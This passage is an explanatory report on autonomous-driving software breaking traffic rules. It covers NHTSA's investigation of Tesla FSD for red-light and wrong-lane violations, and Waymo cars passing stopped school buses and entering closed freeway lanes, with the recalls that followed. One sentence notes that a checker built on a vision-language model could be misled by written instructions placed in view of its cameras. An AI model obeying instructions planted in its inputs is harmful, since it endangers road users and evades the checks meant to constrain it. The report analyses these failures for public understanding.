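Waymo's "hard backstop" is a check of this general kind, though it is partly learned. Nvidia, which sells computers and driving software to carmakers, uses a different arrangement. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that its learned driving model runs alongside a conventional driving system, and that an evaluator falls back on the conventional system when its confidence in the learned model is too low. Tesla's arrangement is harder to judge from outside. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked the company to describe how FSD works, including what it does when the map conflicts with what the cameras detect.

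A checker makes the fourth step of the assumption much stronger, because an odd output from the network no longer goes straight to the wheels. It does little for the other steps. If it uses the planner's perception software, it will repeat that software's mistakes about the colour of a light. If its rule for stop signs contained Tesla's seven conditions, it would approve every rolling stop. Engineers can prove properties of a checker mathematically, as they have with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but the proof assumes that the inputs are correct. A checker built on a vision-language model could also be misled by written instructions placed in view of the cameras.

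The software must also recognise a red light early enough for the car to stop. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a rate of *a* needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 45 mph, about 20 metres per second, gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes 67 metres. If the software recognises the light only 20 metres before the line, stopping in time would take 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage even on a dry road. Every possible trajectory would then break the rule, so the checker needs a last resort, such as braking as hard as possible and warning the driver.

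Tesla's network, like Waymo's research model, is given its destination from outside. Elluswamy lists the navigation route among the network's inputs, along with camera video, the car's own motion and sound. But the network has to learn to follow that route, whereas a conventional planner works from a list of lanes. The network can therefore miss a turn, or make one from the wrong lane, while the destination stays the same.

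### The federal investigation into red lights and wrong lanes

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, numbered PE25012, into traffic violations by cars with FSD engaged. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), estimates that 2,882,566 vehicles have the system. The agency had 58 incidents on file. Of these, 44 came from owners' complaints and the rest from the press and from crash reports, which carmakers must file when a Level 2 system was active within 30 seconds of a crash. The incidents included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but no deaths.

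In most of the reports, the car either entered a junction against a red light or moved into an opposing lane. NHTSA also counted cases in which the car went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane. Some reports appear in more than one row of the table, so the rows in a column do not add up to its total.

| Alleged violation | Crash reports | Complaints | Press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
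| Red lights | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Opposing lane or wrong-way road | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Wrong lane at a junction | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Four of the six red-light crashes caused injuries. In at least some of these incidents, the car apparently stopped at the red light and then drove into the junction while it was still red, so late braking is an unlikely explanation for those cases. The car may have misread the light or mistaken another lane's green for its own, or the planner may have moved off for a reason unrelated to the signal. The complaints also suggest more than one cause. A Houston driver quoted by TribLive complained that the car was going through red lights and "stopping at green lights", which sounds like a perception problem.

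Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state's police and transport authority, NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable. Chance is a poor explanation. Suppose the country has 300,000 junctions with traffic lights, and the 25 red-light reports in the table are separate events, each equally likely to happen at any junction. Those events form 300 pairs, so the chance that any two share a junction is about 300 in 300,000, or one in a thousand. The true chance is higher, because traffic is far from even and two reports may describe one event. Even so, something about the intersection probably caused the software to make the same mistake each time, perhaps the position of the signals or an error in the map.

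NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action at Joppa, but does not describe the fix. The type of fix matters because a corrected map entry would correct the car's behavior at only one junction. A change to the network might correct it at every junction with a similar layout, but might also cause errors at junctions the car used to handle correctly.

The reports support the claim that FSD can break these rules, sometimes with serious results, but they are not enough to calculate how often it does. Fifty-eight incidents among 2.9 million vehicles is about one for every 50,000, but many owners never complain to a regulator, and many of those vehicles may rarely use FSD. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven with the system on and off.

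### What has happened since

By 3 December 2025 the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 press reports, 80 in all. The total was up 38 per cent from 58 in October, and complaints alone had risen from 44. News coverage has compared these numbers in confusing ways. Ott, in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, compares the 62 complaints with October's 58 incidents, which makes the growth look tiny, while Electrek (2026) puts the increase at 60 per cent.

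In its December letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla must state how the software classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether those classifications were correct, whether they conflicted with the map, and what the software's planned action was. Those answers would distinguish perception failures from planning failures better than anything now public. When a car runs a red light, for example, the log would show whether the software classified the light as green, which is a perception failure, or classified it as red and still planned to proceed, which is a planning failure.

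The answers were due on 19 January 2026. Tesla asked for more time because, according to Asianet Newsable, it had to answer three large requests from the agency at once and still had 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day. The records came from a keyword search, and Tesla said that many such results have nothing to do with traffic violations.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 4 March, gave Tesla a further extension, until 13 April, to submit its tests and software changes for only the current "Supervised" versions of FSD. A second memo with the same title, dated 20 March, set a 17 April deadline for the crash timelines.

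PE25012 is a preliminary evaluation, the first stage on the way to a possible recall. It was still at that stage in October 2026, going by the timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. In March 2026, NHTSA moved a separate FSD investigation, about poor visibility, to the next stage.

### Who is responsible when a supervised car runs a red light

Tesla did not immediately comment when the investigation opened, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025). In Ott's summary, Tesla generally replies that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times.

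NHTSA agrees in its opening document that the driver of a Level 2 car remains fully responsible for obeying traffic law. The main question in the investigation is therefore whether the driver had a real chance to prevent the violation. A driver can intervene when the car fails to slow for a red light some way ahead. Intervening is much harder when the car has stopped and waited, then sets off into cross traffic, or when it swings into the opposing lane with little notice. Several complaints alleged that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do.

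Tesla's reply also doesn't address whether the software can be trusted to obey traffic rules. If the driver has to stop the car from running red lights, the software has no constraint that anyone can rely on, and Tesla more or less concedes this in its warnings to drivers.

Supervision can also fail. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) matched a fatal crash in New Jersey to one of Tesla's crash reports. In July 2025, a 2019 Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a car that was turning left, killing that car's 82-year-old driver, Stephen Field. Local news had treated the crash as ordinary human error, but Tesla's report lists driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". That entry does not show whether the system was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler product, or what the Tesla driver was doing at the time, so the crash cannot simply be added to the FSD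 count.

### Robotaxis in school zones

Tesla's Robotaxis are a clearer test of whether the system itself obeys traffic rules, because no one is at the wheel to catch its mistakes, but there is much less evidence about them. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened a file, DP26010, on a petition alleging that Robotaxis exceed the posted limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists an estimated 1,000 vehicles, described as 2026 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles with the automated driving system (ADS) engaged. The petitioner sent links to three videos. The agency counts four incidents, with no crashes or injuries.

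This is an allegation, and NHTSA is still reviewing whether to investigate it. The agency has 120 days from receiving the petition to decide, so its deadline is about 21 January 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). Lambert also suspects that the figure of 1,000 is the number of vehicles registered for the service in Texas, and that only some of them are carrying passengers.

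A school-zone speed limit is harder to program for than an ordinary one because it usually applies only at certain hours or while a beacon flashes. The software needs the zone's boundaries, the condition that activates the limit, and a way to tell whether that condition currently holds. A car that speeds through may have an old map, may have missed the beacon, or may have registered the zone correctly and driven too fast anyway. A video can show the speed and perhaps the beacon, but NHTSA would need the car's log of the limit it was applying at that moment to tell these explanations apart.

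## Waymo and stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, its red lights flash and a small hinged stop sign, called a stop arm, swings out from its side. All 50 states prohibit passing the bus while these signals are active. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023, according to federal figures in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026).

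In 2025, school districts in Atlanta and Austin recorded Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passing stopped school buses. Tesla's engineers had designed the rolling stop deliberately, but no one has reported that Waymo wrote a rule letting its cars pass a bus while children were getting off. Waymo traced at least some of the incidents to a conflict between two rules that were each reasonable on their own.

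### How one rule defeated another

Waymo described the conflict in a filing of 10 December 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has features that keep a car from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. Going by the filing, the failure happened like this:

1. The car came to a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, and it stopped or began to stop.
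2. While the car was yielding, the software predicted what the vehicles around it were about to do.
3. From those predictions, it concluded that the car might be impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle.
4. It put getting out of the way first, and the car drove on while the bus's signals were still active.

A car should wait for a bus that is loading children, and it should not block a bus that is trying to move. A school bus can trigger both rules. A person can see that a bus with its stop arm out is not trying to move, but software must either predict this correctly or have a rule that gives waiting precedence even when the prediction is wrong. In these encounters, Waymo's software did not make the correct prediction and had no such rule.

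Waymo's software had long included features for priority vehicles, but according to Waymo, the behaviour appeared only with the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo deployed that release widely in mid-September.

A change in one module can disable a rule in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car moves out of the way whenever the estimated probability that it is blocking a priority vehicle is above 50 per cent. The old prediction method gives 10 per cent for a typical stopped school bus, so the car waits. The new method may be more accurate overall, but it gives 60 per cent for some stopped buses, so the car goes. Nobody has edited the rule about school buses or the rule about priority vehicles. The priority-vehicle rule wrongly took precedence before the update too, but this had no effect while the two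 rules never applied at the same time.

Engineers can easily miss a fault like this because each rule passes its own test. To find it, they would have to test the rules together, and a system with 50 rules has 1,225 pairs. A new prediction method can also change which pairs of rules apply at the same time on the road, which is one reason test results from before an update are weaker evidence after it.

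Waymo could have corrected the prediction, the order of precedence or both. It says the updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying still for a school bus with active signals. This fix is more robust than correcting the prediction alone, because a later change to the prediction method should not bring the same conflict back. A formal priority order, which states in advance which rule to follow when two conflict, serves the same purpose. One minor drawback is that a car that really is blocking a public bus must now stay where it is until the school bus switches off its signals. The fix also works only if the software detects those signals.

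This failure occurred at the third of the five steps, which requires the rule to outrank every competing aim. Waymo's cars had a rule about school buses and usually began to follow it. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin school district, said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, although some did not stop at all (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

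### The incidents in Atlanta and Austin

The first case to attract federal attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation, describes a car that came out of a side street facing the right side of the bus. The car stopped, then swung right to clear the front of the bus, turned left in front of it, and drove down the road past its whole left side. On the way it passed students getting off, a crossing arm at the front of the bus, and the stop arm. The stop arm was on the far side of the bus, so the car may not have had a clear view of it at first, but it kept going even after it came around the front, where it would have had a better view.

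NHTSA had only this one media report when it opened its investigation on 17 October, but Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that there had been other incidents. Atlanta's schools eventually reported six, from May to 11 November 2025. In videos of the six, a Waymo crossed a double yellow line at least three times to get around a bus, and in the rest it slowed or stopped briefly before carrying on (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*). A planner might cross the line if it treated the bus as an ordinary obstruction, like the stopped truck in the earlier example, though Waymo has not said that this happened.

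Austin has more complete records, because its school district installed cameras on all 519 buses in 2024. A contractor filters the footage, the district's police review it, and the owner of the car gets a citation by post. The district counted 19 violations by Waymo cars from the start of the school year on 19 August to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* (2025). In one, a student had just crossed in front of the Waymo and was still in the road when the car drove past the bus.

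Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 came from Austin, that leaves seven of the city's 19 violations, and the six in Atlanta, not linked to the defect. Some of these happened before the new prediction method was in wide use. The Atlanta reports start in May, and Austin's start in the first week of classes in August. In its chronology, Waymo also describes an "increased" rate of cars passing school buses, which implies that some did so before. The recalled defect therefore probably made an existing problem worse, and there was at least one other cause that the recall report does not describe.

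### The update and the violations after it

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring picked up what the company now regards as the first known event. The Atlanta incident happened on the same date, but the filing does not give the event's location. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, a more senior board decided on a recall. Waymo owns every affected car and had already updated them all, so the recall required no further work on the vehicles.

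The Austin school district concluded early on that the update had failed. Waymo had told the district in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place, but the district's lawyers wrote on 20 November that five violations had occurred since then (Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025)). These five are better evidence that Waymo reassured the district too soon than that the update failed. The latest of the 19 violations was on 14 November, three days before the last cars received the new software, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old version.

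The later violations are harder to explain. On 1 December a Waymo passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025). With that much time, late detection is an unlikely cause. More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026) describes the video from 19 December, in which an adult and a child cross in front of a Waymo that slows down but does not appear to stop.

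The district and Waymo had tried to solve the problem together in early December. The district lent a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, Waymo brought two cars, and they ran tests for four hours. Hafezizadeh told Ekbatani that his staff had done everything Waymo asked, and that "another two or three violations" followed anyway.

Waymo called the session a "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that the company was by then concerned about whether its software recognised the lights on different buses, a problem of perception rather than precedence. The session was therefore not a test that the cars could pass or fail. Engineers would have needed time to turn the recordings into new software, so violations a week or two later do not show that the work was useless. But Waymo was still collecting basic data about school bus lights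 several weeks after it had described the problem as fixed.

By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations. The rate fell from about 1.5 a week before the update to about 0.7 a week between 17 November and 14 January, counting a further incident on 14 January that federal investigators list. Those eight weeks included school holidays, so the improvement per school day was smaller. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the count in Atlanta had risen from six to nine by late January.

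The Austin district had also demanded a much simpler constraint in its November letter, which told Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. A limit on operating hours is part of the operational design domain. It does not depend on whether the software recognises a flashing light or ranks two rules correctly, because the cars are not driving during those hours. It would also have made Waymo's taxis unavailable when many people commute. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to. According to the district, the company refused (CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025)).

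### A wrong answer from remote assistance

The incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a preliminary account of it in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures but does not order recalls.

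At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up students. It was a clear, dry morning. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, with no divider between them. The bus's red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo was coming the other way, and the NTSB used video to establish what happened next:

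1. The Waymo stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed, in the lane to the right of the Waymo.
5. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

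Nobody was hurt, and nothing in this account points to the defect behind Waymo's recall. The software was uncertain about a fact and did not conclude that the car was blocking the bus. It sent a question to a person, who made the final mistake by giving the wrong answer. The failure was at the second step, perceiving the facts, so the planner's rule about school buses may still have been fully strict that morning.

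Human confirmation, which people often suggest as the remedy when software is unsure, removed a protection in this case because the car was already doing what the law required. If the assistant had never replied and the car had waited for the bus to leave, there would have been no violation.

If an assistant wrongly answers "Yes", the car waits briefly, but a wrong "No" sends it past a bus that is loading children. Suppose that Waymo's cars ask this question 1,000 times about buses whose signals are active, and that assistants wrongly answer "No" in 1 per cent of cases. The cars would then make 10 illegal passes. If a car could move only after two assistants had each answered "No", and their errors were independent, the expected number would fall to 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.1, or one pass in 10,000 questions. In practice, the second assistant would be looking at the same pictures and might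 well make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller.

The wording of the question may also matter, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and a "No" could apply to either. If the software asked the two questions separately, it could compare each answer with its own data and keep waiting if they disagreed. The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered "No", what the assistant could see, or how long the exchange took.

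NHTSA had already asked Waymo about remote assistance in a letter dated 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*. It first asked what role remote assistants play around stopped school buses, and what criteria they or the software use to decide that a car can proceed. It also asked for video of any remote assistance in each incident. Those records should show whether the answer on 12 January was one person's mistake or part of a pattern.

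The NTSB has not published a final finding. When it opened the investigation in January 2026, it expected to need 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The agency is therefore unlikely to state a probable cause before early 2027.

### The comparison with human drivers

Six vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, five of them driven by people. The NTSB describes only the Waymo as stopping first. That fits Waymo's general defence that its cars are better around school buses than people are. The company said in December 2025 that the November update had brought its cars to "a level better than human drivers" (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)), and it repeated the comparison in January.

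People often break this law. Austin's school district used to record 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year, and now records a little over 7,000. Waymo's 24 violations are about one in 300 of that lower number, so its cars break the law less often than the average driver in Austin only if they make up more than one in 300 of the vehicles that meet stopped buses. Waymo says that its cars have thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country, but it doesn't give a figure for Austin, and an "encounter" might include a bus that is driving along. In December, NHTSA asked for the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus, which is the figure needed for this comparison.

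Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the school district's police, noted that about 98 per cent of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo received two dozen. The comparison is not quite fair, because Waymo's many cars together pass far more buses than any one driver does. But Pickford has a point about correction. A citation teaches one person to stop, and it should do more for a fleet that shares its software, since one repair reaches every car. For the same reason, one bad release can make every car worse within days.

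Waymo also points out that its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That claim is about injuries, so it could be true even of a car that regularly passes stopped school buses. A related argument in the recall report is that a car's sensors remained fully able to detect and avoid people while it was passing a bus, and that no collision occurred.

The weakness in that argument is that sensors cannot detect a child hidden behind a vehicle. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a girl who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV on her way to school. Waymo says its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. It also says an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. She had minor injuries. No school bus seems to have been involved,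 but a bus hides far more of the road than an SUV. The law requires traffic to stop for a school bus so that a child's safety does not depend on how fast a driver or computer can react.

The comparison with human drivers also doesn't test the assumption that a self-driving car cannot break a rule. If Waymo's cars obeyed the school bus law in 99.9 per cent of encounters, they might well be better than human drivers, but they would still break it in about one of every thousand encounters.

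### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. It did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to the filing quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents.

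The query covers 2,895 vehicles, fewer than the 3,067 covered by the recall. Waymo may have retired some of its fifth-generation cars in the meantime, but the official figures have varied from the start. NHTSA's first estimate, in October 2025, was 2,000.

NHTSA's "majority" does not match the incidents that school districts have made public, which number 25 before 17 November 2025 (19 in Austin and six in Atlanta) and about nine between then and the end of January. Either the agency knows of many later incidents that nobody has published, or it counts them differently. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), on the blog Bot Mutiny, reports that the filing lists eight citations from Austin and withholds the total as confidential.

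Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026" (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Both statements can be true if most of the incidents took place between late November 2025 and March 2026.

The absence of citations is unlikely to be luck, so Waymo's cars probably did improve in Austin. If the new school year began in mid-August, as the last one did, the district's cameras had been running for about 12 weeks when the query became public. The winter's rate of 0.7 violations a week would have produced about eight citations in that time. If violations occur independently, the chance of seeing none is e⁻⁸, or about one in 3,000. This reasoning assumes that the district was still checking the footage and issuing citations as before, and that Waymo had not sent fewer cars past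 the district's buses.

It is weaker evidence about other cities, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer and many school buses have no cameras. The event that Waymo now treats as the first sign of the defect, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on, never led to a citation. Waymo found it in its own monitoring data. The best test of whether the later repairs worked would be the same kind of data for every stopped school bus that Waymo's cars have encountered since March.

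## Waymo in closed freeway lanes

Waymo began running driverless taxis on California's freeways in November 2025, the same month it corrected how its software handled school buses. Over the next year, its cars drove into closed stretches of freeway at least 24 times. Thirteen of these incidents happened in the spring of 2026 and led to a recall. The other eleven happened that autumn, after Waymo had installed the recall fix, and California then banned the cars from its freeways.

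### Thirteen entries in the spring

The first six incidents happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. In each, the car failed to recognise signs that closed a ramp, drove past them and entered a work zone. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes these incidents and calls the work zones "pre-planned", so in principle the closures could have been on the cars' maps.

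On 20 April, a safety committee at Waymo began reviewing the events. It restricted freeway driving until the company had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of freeway closures. These did not prevent more events on 18 May, when seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area left an open lane, drove between the cones and entered lanes where construction was under way.

In May, a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée drove into a construction zone on Highway 101. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, Slade said the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and "sped up straight away". A highway patrol car chased it, with someone shouting at it to stop, until it left the work zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick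 Fixes*, the safety researcher Koopman counts this ride among the seven.

Waymo stopped its freeway service on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covers all 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver. In the version of the filing that NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements but did not describe a finished remedy. According to the amended version of 2 July, the first cars received new software on 16 June, Waymo "began" to resume freeway service on 25 June, and the last car was updated on 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July, so the service may have come back gradually.

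### Two causes that can act together

In June, Waymo said its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Missing the zone is a failure at the second step of the assumption, and ranking it too low is a failure at the third, as with the school buses. In the filing, Waymo attributed the Phoenix entries to recognition failures but did not specify which cause or causes applied to each of the seven Bay Area entries.

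Nor does it name the other hazards. Koopman thinks the cars may have been getting around backed-up traffic, and Slade's description of a car that tried to merge and could not is consistent with that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner gives a crash a penalty of 10,000 points and driving between cones a penalty of 200. The car's lane is blocked ahead, and it has three choices:

- force its way into dense traffic, with a 5 per cent risk of a crash: 500 points
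- brake hard in front of fast traffic, with a 3 per cent risk: 300 points
- drive between the cones into an empty lane: 200 points

The planner picks the cones. If the programmers raise the penalty for cones to 1,000 points, the car brakes instead. Waymo described this kind of correction when it said the remedy would "more appropriately prioritize construction zones over other freeway hazards".

Ranking alone does not explain why the cars drove fast once they were in the closed lanes. A planner that entered a closed lane as the least bad option should drive slowly there, but Slade's car accelerated, and the filing describes cars driving "at speed". The software had probably classified the lane as an ordinary, empty freeway lane by then. Both causes may therefore have acted in the same ride, with ranking leading the car into the lane and misclassification leading it to accelerate.

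If only one of the two causes is fixed, the car will still enter some closures. Suppose the software recognises 90 of every 100 closures and gives the closure priority in 90 per cent of those cases. The car then stays out of 81. Giving priority to every closure it recognises would raise that to 90, as would recognising every closure. The car would stay out of all 100 only if the software did both.

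A perfect ranking is also hard to define. If a truck swerves into the car's lane, an empty lane behind cones may be the safest place to go, and a hard constraint would forbid it. But people may be working on foot in a closed lane. To allow the escape safely, the software has to determine that the lane is clear of people for some distance, and it can get that wrong too.

### What a perfect rule would do

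Suppose Waymo's programmers wrote the strictest possible rule, which is never to enter a closed lane, whatever the cost. Like a rule about red lights, it depends on what perception and the map report, so the rule in effect is never to enter a lane that the software has classified as closed. There are four possible cases:

| The lane is | The software classifies it as | The rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
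| Closed | Closed | Forbids entry | The car stays out |
| Closed | Open | Allows entry | The car drives into the work zone |
| Open | Closed | Forbids entry | The car refuses a lane it could have used |
| Open | Open | Allows entry | The car drives normally |

The planner follows its rule in all four rows, including the one where the car drives into the work zone. A mathematical proof that the planner never breaks the rule would be correct, but it would not have kept the six cars in Phoenix off the closed ramps.

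Engineers can make missed closures rarer by having the software treat a lane as closed on weaker evidence. This produces more false alarms. Freeways are full of things that resemble a closure, such as cones standing on the shoulder, cones that a crew forgot to collect, and works on the opposite side of the barrier. Suppose the software gives each lane a score from 0 to 100 for how much it looks closed, and that a fleet passes 1,000 closed lanes and 99,000 open lanes with something cone-like nearby. These invented results show the trade:

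| Score needed to treat a lane as closed | Closed lanes missed | Open lanes refused |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50 | 99 |
| 50 | 10 | 990 |
| 10 | 2 | 4,950 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 50 prevents 40 entries and adds 891 false alarms, or about 22 for each entry prevented. Lowering it again to 10 prevents eight more entries and adds 3,960 false alarms, or 495 for each. The second change is worthwhile only if driving into a work zone is at least 495 times as bad as wrongly refusing an open lane.

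The 3,960 false alarms may be acceptable if each one only causes a lane change. But a car that mistakenly classifies every lane ahead as closed may stop on the freeway while traffic approaches from behind at 65 mph. Some of the false alarms could then cause the sort of crash the rule was meant to prevent, so stopping when in doubt is much less safe on a freeway than behind a school bus.

As a milder response, the June remedy has the car slow down when it detects that it "may be" in a construction zone. Engineers can set a low threshold for slowing and a higher one for refusing the lane. Dropping from 65 to 45 mph for half a mile adds about 12 seconds to the trip and cuts the braking distance by more than half. However, slowing creates a speed difference with the traffic behind, and the car won't slow if the software doesn't detect a possible work zone.

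The remedy also includes an improved response to emergency vehicles, limited by the same condition. As Waymo worded it, the improvement applies when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A car that missed the closure might therefore not use the improved response when a patrol car came after it.

### Eleven more in the autumn

Waymo filed a second freeway recall, numbered 26E086, on 19 November 2026. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), which quotes from the filing, reports at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but a few days later three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the same counts and dates the last three incidents to 9 November.

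Wilkins calls the 6 November change a software update. The words "reduce exposure" suggest that it was meant to keep cars away from closures rather than make them better at recognising closures. If so, three cars reached closures that the update had not covered, and they behaved there as cars had before it.

Another group of three Waymos, easy to confuse with this one, entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. By date, they belong among the first eight.

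The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole driverless fleet. It also covers more situations than June's, since a lane can close for a crash or fallen cargo as well as for construction. Waymo's federal filing describes cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so recognition was still part of the problem five months after an update meant to improve it. Wilkins attributes the quoted phrase to California's regulator, but the link leads to the federal filing.

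Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 13 times in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 times in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The count barely fell, but this may understate the remedy's effect, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period and by autumn had more cars and a larger service area in California. The rate per mile could have fallen a good deal, but checking that requires the number of freeway miles driven in each period. The published count also starts on 1 October, so it isn't clear whether there were any entries over the summer.

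Eighteen of the 24 entries happened on four days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November. Because Waymo's cars share their software, a layout of cones that misleads one car will probably mislead every car that follows until somebody changes the map or the route. Waymo could limit such clusters by sending the closure's location to every car as soon as the first one has gone in, but only if somebody notices that first entry. A car that has not recognised a closure cannot report it, so the warning would have to come from a separate monitor, a remote employee or the police.

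### The traffic break and California's order

On 6 November, the day after the Burlingame entries, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break. In a traffic break, officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them, usually so a crew can clear something from the road ahead. Rivers reports that the Waymo moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked the shoulder too.

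No lane was closed here, and there were no cones to detect. Passing was prohibited only because of what the patrol cars were doing. A planner that did not account for this would treat them as slow vehicles with space beside them. The June improvement for emergency vehicles may not have applied either, because nothing in particular indicated a construction zone.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit, barring the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It announced the order on 17 November. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment present. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV added that the November incidents happened despite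 an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections in response to the events of May.

Waymo then also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), the company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

### A flooded road and a hidden officer

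In two other defects from 2026, the software detected the danger or the instruction, but the car still drove where it should not have.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping on "higher speed roadways".

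That filing does not explain why the car failed to stop. The software may have had no rule requiring it to stop, or it may have given a competing aim priority over the rule. The second seems more likely because the defect is confined to faster roads, where stopping brings a greater risk from traffic behind. The remedy in the construction recall two months later included slowing down on uncertain evidence. Slowing down makes a car less likely to kill a road worker and gives it more time to collect evidence, but it does not reduce the depth of the water the car might enter. Slowing for a possible flood helps only if the car then stops before the water's edge, unless it has established that the road is passable.

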